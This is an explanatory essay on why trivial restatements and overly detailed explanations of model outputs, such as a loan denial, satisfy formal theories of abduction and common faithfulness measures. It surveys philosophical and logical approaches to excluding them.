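# Ruling out trivial restatements as explanations of model behaviour

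## What counts as a restatement and what counts as too specific

An explanation of a machine-learning model's behaviour answers a question about why the model did something, such as refusing a request or turning down a loan application, or why one of its internal parts responds to a certain kind of text. Engineers want explanations to help them find faults, and people affected by a model's decisions want them to help contest those decisions. Researchers have built many automatic methods for producing explanations, and language models write explanations of their own outputs when asked.

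Some true explanations of model behaviour are worthless because they are trivial restatements or are overly specific. A *trivial restatement* repeats the fact to be explained, in the same or different words, as in "the model refused because it declines such requests". An *overly specific explanation* contains detail that the fact does not depend on, so it covers few other cases. The extreme case is a list of every value in the model's input, which explains only one output. Formal definitions of explanation often allow both kinds. In the usual theories of abduction (reasoning from an observed fact to a hypothesis that would explain it), every fact explains itself unless the theorist adds a condition to prevent this. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many such conditions, which do not all exclude the same things.

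### One loan, four explanations

A hypothetical model decides loan applications from five yes/no inputs. It denies the loan if the applicant has a low income and high debt, or if she has defaulted before. The other two inputs, whether she is under 30 and whether she lives in a city, do not affect its decision. One applicant has a low income, high debt and no previous default. She is under 30 and does not live in a city. The model denies her the loan, and four people explain why.

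| Explanation | Applicants it fits | What it reveals about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Denied because the model's output was deny" | Everyone the model denies | Nothing |
| "Denied because she does not qualify" | Everyone the model denies | Nothing, if "qualify" only means "get the model's approval" |
| "Low income, high debt, no default, under 30, not urban" | Only those who match her on all five inputs | That this combination leads to denial |
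| "Low income and high debt" | Everyone with both, whatever the other three values | One of the two routes to denial |

Whether "She does not qualify" is more than a restatement of the model's decision depends on what "qualify" means. If the bank has a written lending standard that exists apart from the model, the sentence is a claim that the model follows that standard, and the claim could be false. If "qualify" has no meaning beyond the model's decision, the sentence only restates that decision, though a check for repeated wording would miss this because "qualify" is a new word.

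The five-value list has a different fault. Anyone with those five values will be denied, but a reader cannot tell from the list which values led to the denial. It even includes "no default", the only value that counts in her favour under the rule. Either lowering her debt or raising her income would get her approved, but changing her age to 45 or moving her to the city would not. The explanation "low income and high debt" includes only the two values that matter.

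Lenders in the United States face this problem when they turn down an application. They have to send a notice listing the "principal reasons", as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes, and developers have proposed algorithms to write those notices.

### Opium and its dormitive virtue

The stock example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Near the end, the performers stage a mock medical examination of the hypochondriac of the title. When the doctors ask him why opium makes people sleep, he replies in comic Latin that it has a dormitive virtue, "whose nature it is to make the senses drowsy". They applaud and admit him to the profession.

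Philosophers of the period made the same complaint, and Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects several examples. Joseph Glanvill dismissed the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat as "an empty dry return to the Question", and John Locke observed that attributing digestion to a digestive faculty just attributes it to something able to digest. Taylor sorts the objections, old and new, under circularity, mystery, missing causal detail and excessive specificity. The first two form a dilemma. If the dormitive virtue is just the pattern of people falling asleep after taking opium, the explanation is circular. If it is something behind the pattern, it is mysterious, because nobody has described it and the only evidence for it is the pattern.

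David Lewis defends the doctor's phrase in *Causal Explanation*. He argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and that even a little information counts. He tests the phrase by asking whether it rules out any hypothesis about how the patient came to fall asleep, and it does. Suppose opium were inert, and merchants who wanted to sell it as a sedative secretly gave the patient a real one after every dose. Sleep would follow opium every time, but nothing in the opium would be responsible. The doctor rules this out by placing the cause in the opium, though he leaves all the chemistry open.

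"The model's output was deny" fails the test when the fact to be explained is the model's output, because it rules out no hypothesis about how the model reached that output. (Lewis remarks in passing that nobody could explain an event just by saying that it took place.) The same statement passes if the fact to be explained is the letter from the bank, since an applicant who suspects that a loan officer overruled the model learns something from hearing that the model's output was deny.

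Some metaphysicians would go further than Lewis. Taylor points to work on dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility. Alexander Bird explains why no ten-ton sphere of uranium exists by citing uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. This explanation has the same form as the one about opium. Taylor does not rule for or against such explanations in general. She asks whether an explanation reports something the fact really depends on, and then whether that sort of dependence suits the occasion. The dormitive virtue might satisfy a metaphysician, but a doctor normally wants a mechanism: opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides that the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain.

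Someone might similarly say that "the model refuses because it has a refusal direction". A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be more or less strongly present. If no further facts are given, "refusal direction" means only "whatever inside the network makes it refuse". By Lewis's test, the sentence still excludes the possibility that a separate filter between the network and the user replaces the network's answer with a refusal, but it excludes very little else. The filter corresponds to the opium merchants in the earlier example.

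A researcher could make it informative by adding facts of several kinds:

- She could find the direction by measurements on one set of prompts and use it to predict refusals on others. Otherwise the name may just relabel the refusals that went into finding it.
- She could show that refusals depend on the direction. If she removes it, the model should stop refusing harmful requests, and if she adds it, the model should refuse to give a cake recipe, with its other abilities roughly intact.
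- She could find out what in a request strengthens the direction. Until she does, nobody can say why one request drew a refusal and a similar one did not.

Another of Lewis's cases shows how much a researcher explains by only locating the direction. Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. Having antibodies doesn't cause his immunity, because his immunity consists in having them. On Lewis's account, citing the antibodies explains the fact that something protects Walt by identifying what it is. It doesn't explain how Walt came to have them, and locating the direction likewise wouldn't explain how the model came to have it.

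### Outputs, behaviours and components

Whether a sentence restates a fact depends on which fact you want to explain. With models, the fact can be one of three kinds. The first is a single output, such as the denial of one applicant. The second is a general behaviour, such as how the model treats people with high debts or its refusal to answer questions about explosives. The third is what an internal component does and how, where the component might be a direction or a group of neurons.

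The same sentence can explain one behaviour and merely restate another. "The model denies anyone with a low income and high debt" is a decent explanation of why a particular applicant was denied, but it only repeats the behaviour when the question is why the model denies such people. The same is true of "it declines such requests". Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a single refusal might be a fluke, and a user who hears that the model regularly declines such requests learns that it probably wasn't. But the sentence doesn't explain why the model regularly refuses. Similarly, if someone asks what a component does, calling it "the refusal component" only gives them its name.

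Taylor notes that most of the controversy is about the general claim that opium reliably causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Philosophers find it easier to accept that Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, or that she fell asleep faster than Sarah, who took none. The phrase is therefore easier to defend when Lewis's doctor uses it about a single patient than as an answer to Molière's examiners, who asked about opium in general. But the merchants' trick covers every dose, so the same defence also applies to the general claim.

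The form that excess detail takes also depends on what is being explained. For one output, it is the five-value list. For the loan model's general behaviour, it would be a table of all 32 possible applicants with the verdict for each. The table would be complete and correct, but a reader would still have to work out the rule from it. For a component, it would be a log of its activity on every text anyone had tried.

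### Semantic and pragmatic criteria

Conditions that exclude bad explanations can be semantic or pragmatic. A *semantic criterion* concerns only how an explanation relates to the fact and the background theory. For example, "Every value in the explanation must make a difference to the output" excludes the five-value list whether the listener is the applicant, the bank's engineer or a judge. A *pragmatic criterion* depends on the question, the listener's knowledge or the use of the explanation. For example, "The explanation must contain something the listener did not know" may exclude an explanation for one listener but not for another.

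An applicant who is told that a model denied her for "low income and high debt" already knows what she earns and owes, but she learns that the model used those facts and ignored her age. An engineer who knows the model's rule but hasn't seen her file learns that her income is low and her debt is high, while one who has also seen the file learns nothing. If she asks why the model denied her and not her brother, who earns as little as she does, the answer she needs is her debt alone.

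Lewis's list of ways to explain badly includes both types of fault. The content is at fault when the information is true but weak, excluding few of the ways the event could have come about. Other faults depend on the listener, who may already know the information or may have had a different question. Lewis denies that these faults show explanation has a special pragmatics of its own, since they would also spoil a description of Melbourne's rail and tram network.

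Other accounts give the listener a larger role. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, settle for one or two causes out of very many, and fit what they say to what they think the other person believes. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) build a formal theory of causal explanation on a theory of conversation, and argue that widely recognised virtues of explanations emerge from it. If they are right, some conditions that look semantic may be by-products of what makes an answer helpful. However, Taylor points out that even committed pragmatists struggle to accommodate an explanation that is absolutely circular.

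### Faithfulness

Machine-learning researchers mostly test explanations for something else. *Faithfulness*, in the definition that Shanklin and colleagues use, is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences of 2023 and 2024. By its count 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% gave any formal definition of what their explanations were supposed to achieve. (The figures are approximate: when the researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%.)

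A restatement can be perfectly faithful. "The model's output was deny" is correct, and it cannot misrepresent the model's reasons because it mentions none. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely sufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful.

The five-value list also does well on two measures that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, which apply to explanations that select some of the inputs. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the model's score for its answer when it receives only the selected inputs, so a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when it receives everything except the selected inputs, so a large drop is good. Let the score be 1 for deny and 0 for approve, and let a missing input count as "no". With all five values kept, the score stays at 1 and the drop is 0, the best possible sufficiency. With all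 five removed, the input describes an applicant with no low income, no high debt and no default, so the model approves her. The drop is 1, the best possible comprehensiveness. "Low income and high debt" gets the same results, so neither measure penalises the list for its extra values. A restatement selects no inputs, and if an evaluator scores it as an empty selection, it gets the worst result on both measures.

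Other tests have the same gap. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful if every case that matches it receives the same prediction. On three credit and loan datasets, explanations from LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model, had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, while the other methods all scored zero. The five-value list would also score zero, because only one combination of answers matches it, so every matching case receives the same prediction, denial.

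One test of explanations in ordinary language inserts a word into the input. If the word changes the model's answer, the explanation has to mention it. A model that copies its entire input as its explanation always passes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, proved that a model can get a perfect score on this test even if the words it mentions are statistically independent of the words that affected its answer. They favour measures that compare how often explanations mention influential words with how often they mention words that had no influence. Copying the whole input earns no credit on these measures.

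A stricter definition of faithfulness can exclude both failures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, write about the reasoning steps that a language model produces before its answer. They require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and to describe correctly how these relate. A restatement identifies none. They also require each step to be causally relevant, so that a statement fails if its negation would leave the answer unchanged. "Under 30" fails on that ground, and the five-value list with it. In work on models that process graphs, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) similarly describes faithfulness as containing "all and only" the elements responsible for the prediction. (The paper's "Trivial Explanations" are small subgraphs that set one class apart from another, and have nothing to do with restatement.)

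Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that evaluators have to justify the choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. Some definitions also involve an observer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer who has already seen the model's answer predict what the model will do on related inputs. "The output was deny" doesn't help her do this, and neither does the five-value list if she already has the applicant's file. From "low income and high debt", she can predict that the applicant would get the loan after paying off the debt, but not after merely turning thirty.

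## Why every fact explains itself in the theory of abduction

In some theories of abduction, every fact explains itself. Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, count a statement as an explanation of a fact if believing the statement would lead someone to believe the fact. By this definition, "The model's output was deny" explains why the model's output was deny, even though it does not help predict how the model will treat other applicants. Boutilier and Becher had already noticed that facts explain themselves under this definition in a shorter 1993 paper with the same title, and they chose not to change the definition to prevent it.

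Every fact also explains itself in simpler theories. On the traditional view, an explanation together with background knowledge has to entail the fact, and every statement entails itself. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example of a sore elbow explaining a sore elbow. Requiring explanations to be consistent rules out contradictions, which would otherwise explain everything because they entail everything. But "she has a sore elbow" is consistent, so it still explains itself.

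Boutilier and Becher wanted to replace entailment because everyday explanations have exceptions. A sprinkler explains wet grass, even though the grass would have stayed dry if the water main had been broken. They also wanted to cover facts that conflict with what someone already believes, since those most urgently need explaining.

### Beliefs and possible worlds

The theory describes an agent, who can be a person or a program. The agent's *belief set* contains everything she believes and everything that follows logically from those beliefs. She either believes a given statement, rejects it by believing its negation, or leaves it open.

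She also has a *plausibility ordering*, which ranks possible worlds (complete ways that things could be). All her beliefs are true in the top-ranked worlds. Every lower world conflicts with something she believes, and the lower it is, the less willing she would be to accept it.

Boutilier and Becher illustrate the theory with wet grass. Suppose a gardener believes that it hasn't rained, that her sprinkler is off, that nothing is covering the lawn and that the grass is dry. The following ranking fits their example:

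| Level | Rain | Sprinkler | Lawn covered | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (her beliefs) | No | Off | No | Dry |
| 2 | Yes | Off | No | Wet |
| 2 | No | On | No | Wet |
| 3 | Yes | On | No | Wet |
| 4 | Yes | Off | Yes | Dry |

All other worlds are lower still.

The ranking determines how she would change her mind. If she came to believe A, she would believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where A is true. The conditional "if A were believed, B would be" therefore holds, and A *leads to* B, when B is true in all of those worlds.

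Rain leads to wet grass because the grass is wet in the most plausible world where it rains. In another rainy world, a cover keeps the grass dry, but that world is less plausible, so it makes no difference. Rain and a covered lawn together lead to dry grass. Entailment can't work like this, because if rain entailed wet grass, then rain and a cover would entail it too.

### Three conditions on an explanation

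A statement A is a *predictive explanation* of a fact B if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B have the same standing. The agent believes both, rejects both or leaves both open.
2. A leads to B.
3. Not-B leads to not-A.

The requirement of equal standing prevents some odd results. Suppose the gardener believes the grass is dry but has no idea whether the sprinkler is on. She thinks the grass is dry even though the sprinkler may already be on, so learning that it is on wouldn't persuade her that the grass is wet. Or suppose she has no idea whether the grass is wet but is sure that it hasn't rained. Finding wet grass would conflict with nothing she believed, and it would be strange for her to explain it by rain, which she had ruled out.

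The third condition matters when she already believes the fact. If she believes that the grass is wet and that it is green, then "the grass is green" leads to "the grass is wet", because both are true in all her top-ranked worlds. But the grass isn't wet because it is green. Boutilier and Becher ask whether A would restore her belief in B if she gave that belief up, and they prove that she can check this by asking what she would believe if B were false. If the grass were dry, she would conclude that it hadn't rained, so rain meets the condition. She would still think the grass was green, so the condition rules out greenness as an explanation.

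Someone who applies the definition has to check only one of the two conditionals. If the agent believes B, they check that not-B leads to not-A. Otherwise, they check that A leads to B.

None of these conditions mentions causes. Boutilier and Becher acknowledged that if rain explains wet grass, wet grass can also explain rain, because believing that the grass is wet may lead someone to believe it rained. They hoped that a later version of the theory would separate causes from evidence.

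### Why no other explanation outranks the restatement

Many statements can meet the three conditions. A tanker full of milk exploding in front of the yard would explain the wet grass, because anyone who believed it had happened would expect the grass to be wet. Boutilier and Becher therefore rank explanations by plausibility. A statement is as plausible as the most plausible world in which it is true. In the gardener's ranking, rain and the sprinkler are both at level 2, so they are equally good explanations. Rain and the sprinkler together are less plausible, at level 3, and the tanker is far less plausible than that.

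"The grass is wet" is also at level 2. It does at least as well as every other explanation of the wet grass, and the same is true of any fact B:

1. B has the same standing as itself. B is true in all the most plausible B-worlds, so B leads to B. For the same reason, not-B leads to not-B. B therefore meets all three conditions on an explanation of B.
2. Now take any other explanation A. Since A leads to B, B is true in the most plausible A-worlds.
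3. Those worlds are therefore B-worlds as well, so some B-world is at least as plausible as the best A-world.
4. B therefore ranks at least as high as A.

Boutilier and Becher call an explanation *preferred* if no other explanation outranks it. By this argument, the restatement is always preferred, and any other explanation is preferred only if it ties with the restatement.

The theory also has a weaker kind of explanation, which only has to make the fact possible. For example, Fred normally shops at the nearest of three supermarkets, but today he went to one of the other two. His dislike of the service at the nearest one helps explain this, although it doesn't predict which of the others he would choose. A restatement also meets this weaker standard, because every predictive explanation does.

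Rewording a fact does not change the result. If "she does not qualify" just means that the model denied her, it is true in exactly the same worlds as "the model denied her", so the two sentences pass the same tests and have the same rank.

The loan model shows how the ranking treats the two kinds of worthless explanation. Suppose an engineer knows the model's rule but hasn't seen the applicant's file. She expects the model to approve the loan, and thinks that if it doesn't, the most likely reason is a previous default. "Low income and high debt" also leads to denial but ranks below "previous default", while "the model denied her" ranks level with it. The five-value list can't rank above "low income and high debt", because every applicant who fits the list also fits the shorter explanation. So adding detail never raises an explanation's rank, but a restatement always ranks at the top.

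This ranking only separates explanations of facts that the agent rejects. Once the applicant has opened the bank's letter, she believes that the model denied her. Any explanation must then be something else she believes, and all her beliefs are equally plausible to her. Boutilier and Becher considered ranking the explanations by how plausible they were to her before she accepted the fact, but proved that all of them would still tie for first place. Most people who ask about a model's output have already seen it, so for them the ranking doesn't separate restatements from useful explanations.

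### The same result with probabilities

A theory based on probability has the same problem. P(B | B) is 1, so no other statement can make B more likely. If A entails B, then P(B) is at least as high as P(A), because B is true whenever A is. As an explanation of B, B itself therefore does at least as well as A on both predictive force and prior probability.

If A makes B likely but not certain, B can be less probable than A, but only slightly, because P(B) is at least P(A) × P(B | A). For example, if rain wets the grass 95% of the time, the probability of wet grass is at least 95% of the probability of rain.

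*Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) compares two ways of ranking explanations by probability. The first, based on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's work, uses *explanatory power*. In the paper's version, this is the probability of the fact given the explanation, divided by the probability of the fact beforehand. The second, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, uses the probability of the explanation given the fact.

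In their example, a bag holds 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads nine times out of ten, and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails. Chajewska and Halpern discuss the two types of coin as explanations. The last row of this table adds the restatement:

| Explanation of the tails | Probability before the toss | Explanatory power | Probability given tails |
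|---|---|---|---|
| The coin favours heads | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The coin favours tails | 0.01 | 8.33 | 0.08 |
| The coin landed tails | 0.108 | 9.26 | 1 |

The rare coin that tends to land tails ranks higher by explanatory power, but the common type ranks higher by probability given the fact, even though drawing a common coin makes tails less likely. The restatement ranks first on both measures.

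Chajewska and Halpern propose that one explanation should beat another only if it does at least as well on both explanatory power and prior probability. By that standard, the restatement would beat "the coin favours tails". It would neither beat nor lose to "the coin favours heads", which has a higher prior probability but less explanatory power. They rule out the restatement by requiring an explanation to come causally before the fact it explains, which a fact cannot do for itself.

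### Uninformative explanations

Boutilier and Becher could have added a similar condition to their definition. In the 1993 paper, they argue that this would misidentify the problem with a restatement, which is that it is uninformative. Its plausibility is not the problem, and neither is its predictive power, since anyone who accepts the restatement will certainly accept the fact. They suggest excluding restatements by pragmatic rules like the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, and they leave irrelevant detail to pragmatics too. They also point out that programs for diagnosing faults usually avoid restatements because they choose explanations from a fixed list of possible faults.

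An example from Harding and colleagues lets us count how much an explanation tells someone. Their listener, Bob, knows that an effect occurs if A and B are both present or if C is, and he knows that it has occurred. That leaves five possible combinations of A, B and C. The loan model's rule has the same structure, with low income and high debt as A and B and a previous default as C, so an engineer who knows the rule and the verdict, but not her file, also has five combinations to consider. "The model denied her" leaves all five. "She had defaulted" would leave four, and "low income and high debt" leaves two. The conditions on a predictive explanation don't take these differences into account.

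It is less clear that this makes the exclusion pragmatic. Some listeners would learn something from "the model denied her", but anyone who asks why the model denied her already knows that it did. The restatement is useless to everyone who asks, so a theorist could just as well build the exclusion into the definition.

Boutilier and Becher could reply that their theory also covers facts that the agent doesn't yet believe, but restatements are useless there too. If the gardener wants the grass to be wet, she can look for a statement that would lead to wet grass if it were true, such as "the sprinkler is on", and then make it true. "The grass is wet" meets the same conditions, but as a plan it only restates her goal.

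Páez's *Explanation, Understanding, and Belief Revision* gives a reason to doubt that inducing belief is the right test. Someone can be certain of a fact and still understand it poorly. On his account, understanding a fact depends on how well it fits with the person's other beliefs, and an explanation should supply something that made the fact more or less likely. A restatement doesn't do this, so if Páez is right, it fails as an explanation and is not merely unhelpful.

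The engineer might have read the log and already be certain that the model denied the applicant. She doesn't know how the denial connects to anything else about the applicant or the model. The restatement still gets the highest possible rating under Boutilier and Becher's definition, because the definition measures only whether an explanation would make her believe the denial, which she already does.

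### Whether a root node explains itself

Boutilier and Becher also use causal networks to justify allowing restatements. A causal network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. People normally explain a node's value by citing its ancestors, the nodes further back along the arrows. A *root node* has no arrows leading into it, so it has no ancestors. Boutilier and Becher argue that the only suitable explanation of its value is the trivial one, because no model can trace causes back forever. In a footnote, they imagine someone who explains the wet grass by saying that it rained and, when asked why it rained, answers "It just did!"

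The 1993 paper argues that if no fact explained itself, every chain of explanations would have to go on forever or go in a circle. But a chain could also end with a fact that has no explanation, so the argument shows only that people must stop explaining somewhere, not that the last fact explains itself.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that some facts have no explanation. On their definition, an explanation must be something the agent doesn't already know. They allow a fact to count as its own cause in a trivial sense, but not as its own explanation, because the agent already knows it. They think this matches ordinary speech, in which people call some events inexplicable.

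Halpern and Pearl give the example of a television that has sound but no picture. The only cause the owner knows of is a faulty picture tube, but she also knows that the picture sometimes disappears when the tube is fine. The faulty tube isn't a full explanation, because something else might be responsible even if the tube is faulty. The only cause that covers all the possibilities is the missing picture itself, which the definition excludes, so the missing picture has no full explanation. The faulty tube can still be a good partial explanation. If there is a 10% chance that the unknown cause is at work when the tube is faulty, Halpern and Pearl give the faulty tube a score of 0.9.

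Boutilier and Becher's own definition also weakens their argument. Because it doesn't distinguish causes from evidence, rain can have an explanation other than itself even when it is a root node. Wet grass would count as one, since it leads the gardener to believe that it rained. To make the restatement the only explanation of rain, they have to require that explanations cite causes. But then an explanation of a node's value must cite the node's ancestors, and no node is its own ancestor, so they would need a special exception to let a root node explain itself.

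Whether a fact is a root node also depends on who draws the network. Rain might have no causes in a gardener's network, but a meteorologist's would include air pressure and humidity. In Halpern and Pearl's television example, the missing picture gains an explanation if the owner adds a node for the mysterious cause, even though she has learned nothing new about the television. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain the inexplicable, or to naming a cluster of symptoms so that doctors can cite the name as an explanation. The bare name "refusal direction" can be cited as an explanation in the same way.

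"It just did" is therefore better understood as an admission that the speaker knows of no cause, or that her network doesn't include one. This admission can be false, as it would be if a gardener who had read the forecast said she knew of no cause. "It rained because it rained" is less informative. It doesn't indicate whether a cause is available, so it can't be false in this way.

There is still a practical case for Boutilier and Becher's definition, under which a program can always return something when a user asks for an explanation. If the only result is the fact itself, the programmer can have the program report that it found no further cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the program would return nothing in that case, and the programmer would have to turn that into the same report. The user would learn the same thing either way, as long as the first program did not present the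 restatement as an ordinary explanation.

*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) describes a later version of Halpern's definition that uses a label of this kind. In that version, something the agent already knows can still be an explanation, but it counts as trivial. Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning and a dropped match. Anyone who knows this and sees the fire can infer that someone dropped a match, so the match is a trivial explanation. But the match is still a cause of the fire, and citing it doesn't just repeat that there was a fire.

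### When a restatement or a complete list is useful

Boutilier and Becher remark that trivial or overly specific explanations may be desirable in many cases. For example, they say that root nodes call for a trivial explanation. Their 1995 article also cites work on language interpretation, which often needs the most specific explanation available.

The root-node argument gives little support to "the model refused because it refused". A model's output depends on its input and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so it isn't a root node in any network that includes them. A user who can't see inside the model may not know why it refused, but she should say so rather than offer the refusal as its own explanation. The causes of the inputs, though, are outside the model. If someone asks why the applicant's income is low, an engineer with only the loan model can only report that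 the file lists a low income.

Random choice is a harder case. Suppose a language model has a 50% chance of refusing a particular request, and it answers the first time and refuses the second. The request and the model's parameters explain why the chance is 50%, but they are the same both times, so they can't explain why the results differed. "It just did" is a reasonable answer to why the model refused the second time but not the first. An engineer might also cite the *random seed*, a number that determines the program's random choices. If she can use the seed to replay the refusal exactly, it is more than a name for an unknown cause. But it doesn't explain why the model is likely to refuse such requests.

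Complete detail is useful when someone needs to reproduce an output. An engineer investigating a strange refusal may need the full text of the request, the model version and the random seed. Most of these details may turn out not to matter, but she doesn't yet know which ones do, and the refusal may not happen again if she leaves one of those out.

The five-value list could help the bank in the same way when it tests a new version of its loan model. The old version ignored whether an applicant was under 30, but the new one may not. To rerun the applicant's case, the bank needs all five values, including the three that played no part in her denial.

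## Banning self-explanation in the definition of explanation

Boutilier and Becher relied on pragmatic rules to exclude restatements. Other logicians have written the exclusion into the definition of explanation by adding conditions on which statements may entail the fact being explained. These conditions are semantic because they apply in the same way whoever is asking.

Aliseda (2007), in *Abductive Reasoning*, treats abduction as a relation between a background theory, a hypothesis and an observed fact. Her account allows several kinds of reasoning to connect the three. For the deductive kind, Niiniluoto (2007), in *Structural Rules for Abduction*, lists four conditions from her work:

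1. The theory and the hypothesis together entail the fact.
2. The theory and the hypothesis are consistent with each other.
3. The theory alone does not entail the fact.
4. The hypothesis alone does not entail the fact.

Suppose an engineer's theory consists of the loan model's rule, and she wants to explain why the model denied the applicant. "Low income and high debt" meets all four conditions. It entails the denial when combined with the rule, but not on its own. "Denied" fails condition 4, because every statement entails itself. "Denied, and not urban" also fails, because it still entails the denial, as does any longer statement that includes the denial. A ban on repeating the fact exactly would have missed this statement, since it adds something about where the applicant lives.

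The engineer has to leave the denial out of her theory, even though she already knows about it. Otherwise the theory alone would entail the denial, and by condition 3 nothing could explain it. The conditions also don't rule out excess detail. The five-value list entails the denial only together with the rule, so it meets the conditions, just as "low income and high debt" does.

The ban on self-explanation has a side effect, which is that explanations no longer always chain together. Suppose the theory includes the fact that the bank sends a rejection letter to everyone the model denies and to nobody else. Then "the model denied her" explains the letter, and "the bank sent her a rejection letter" explains the denial. If explanations always chained, the denial would explain itself. The chaining rule that Niiniluoto gives therefore has an exception for cases where the first statement entails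 the last. (The letter counts as an explanation only because these conditions, like Boutilier and Becher's, do not mention causes.)

### A conditional that meets every condition

A restatement can satisfy all four conditions if it is phrased as a conditional. Suppose the engineer's theory also contains a statement H that has nothing to do with the applicant, such as "the bank has a branch in Leeds". The engineer's hypothesis is "if the bank has a branch in Leeds, then the model denied the applicant". In standard logic, a conditional like this is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so the two parts need not be related.

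The hypothesis meets each condition:

1. The theory contains H, so together with "if H, then denied" it entails the denial.
2. The theory leaves open whether the model denied her, so it is consistent with the hypothesis.
3. For the same reason, the theory alone does not entail the denial.
4. The hypothesis alone does not entail the denial, because H could have been false.

But the branch in Leeds does not affect the model's decision. To anyone who knows the branch exists, "if H, then denied" gives the same information as "denied".

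This problem arises even without an odd statement like H. *Abduction as Deductive Saturation* studies almost the same conditions and proves that the weakest hypothesis that, together with a theory, entails a fact is always equivalent to "if the theory is true, then so is the fact". Every other hypothesis that does this entails that conditional, so if the conditional is inconsistent with the theory, or entails the fact by itself, the others have the same fault. Therefore, whenever any hypothesis meets the conditions, the empty conditional does too. In the loan example, the conditional is "if the model follows its rule, then it denied her".

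The paper argues that a rational agent would often prefer a stronger hypothesis to the weakest one. In one example, the theory is "p or q" and the fact to be explained is q. The weakest hypothesis is "not-p or q", which is equivalent to "if p, then q", but according to the paper, "not-p" is a better explanation. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer "not-p" to the conditional, though the conditional still meets the definition. The preferred hypothesis can also be close to a restatement. If the theory is that a language model either answered a request or refused it, the preferred explanation of "it refused" would be "it did not answer".

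### Laws and particular conditions

The conditions go back to a much older theory of scientific explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that an explanation is a deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. The premises must be true and testable, and the conclusion must not follow without the law. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The explanation combines laws about how heat travels and how glass and mercury expand with particular conditions, such as the thermometer being a glass tube in hot water. Together, these entail that the glass expands first, so the mercury has more room and drops.

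They then defined explanation more precisely for a simple formal language. An explanation of a particular fact E has two parts: a general theory T and a statement C of particular conditions. E must follow from T and C together, but not from C alone. Without that requirement, the law of gravitation and "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" would together count as an explanation of why Mary is blonde. The requirement also rules out "Denied, and not urban".

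Hempel and Oppenheim saw that a conditional could get round this requirement. Their example explains the snow on Mount Everest by the law that all metals conduct heat well. One instance of the law is "if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well". Let C be the statement that if this instance is true, Everest is snowcapped. C is true because Everest is snowcapped. The law and C together entail that Everest is snowcapped, and C alone does not.

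To exclude such cases, they added a clause about verification that uses *basic sentences*, which are simple statements about particular things, such as "her debt is high", and their negations. Some set of basic sentences must entail C without entailing E or contradicting T, so that it is possible to check the conditions without checking the fact itself. The Everest conditional fails because there are only two ways to verify it. One is to find that the Eiffel Tower is metal and conducts heat badly, which contradicts the law, and the other is to verify that Everest is snowcapped. "If H, then denied" fails for the same reason whenever the theory entails H.

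Hempel and Oppenheim also considered a stricter ban, which would forbid the conditions and the fact being explained from sharing any content. Suppose the fact is "the model denied her and she is under 30", and the conditions are "low income, high debt and under 30". The model's rule explains the denial, but "under 30" only explains itself. They called this partial self-explanation, and the stricter ban would rule it out.

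The trouble is that good explanations share content with the fact too. Write P for "low income and high debt" and Q for "denied". Both can be split in two without changing their meaning:

- P is equivalent to "(P or Q) and (P or not-Q)".
- Q is equivalent to "(P or Q) and (not-P or Q)".

The fact Q is equivalent to "P or Q" together with "not-P or Q". The model's rule alone implies "not-P or Q", so the conditions only have to supply "P or Q", which is itself part of the fact. Written this way, an explanation that nobody would object to is partly a restatement. Hempel and Oppenheim proved that every explanation of a particular fact divides like this, into a part that the theory explains by itself and a part that explains itself. A ban on shared content would leave only explanations in which the particular conditions are unnecessary. Hempel and Oppenheim could find no principled way to allow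 some overlap and forbid the rest, so they allowed all of it.

Their definition covers only explanations of particular facts, not of general laws. Someone could "explain" Kepler's laws of planetary motion by deriving them from a law that combines them with Boyle's law about gases. They considered this pointless because Kepler's laws would be explaining themselves, whereas Newton's laws do explain them. But they had no general test to separate the two cases and left the problem open. The same problem arises for a model's general behaviour. The statement "The model denies everyone with a low income and high debt, and it denies everyone who has defaulted" entails that the model denies everyone with a low income and high debt, but does not explain why.

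### The theorem of 1961

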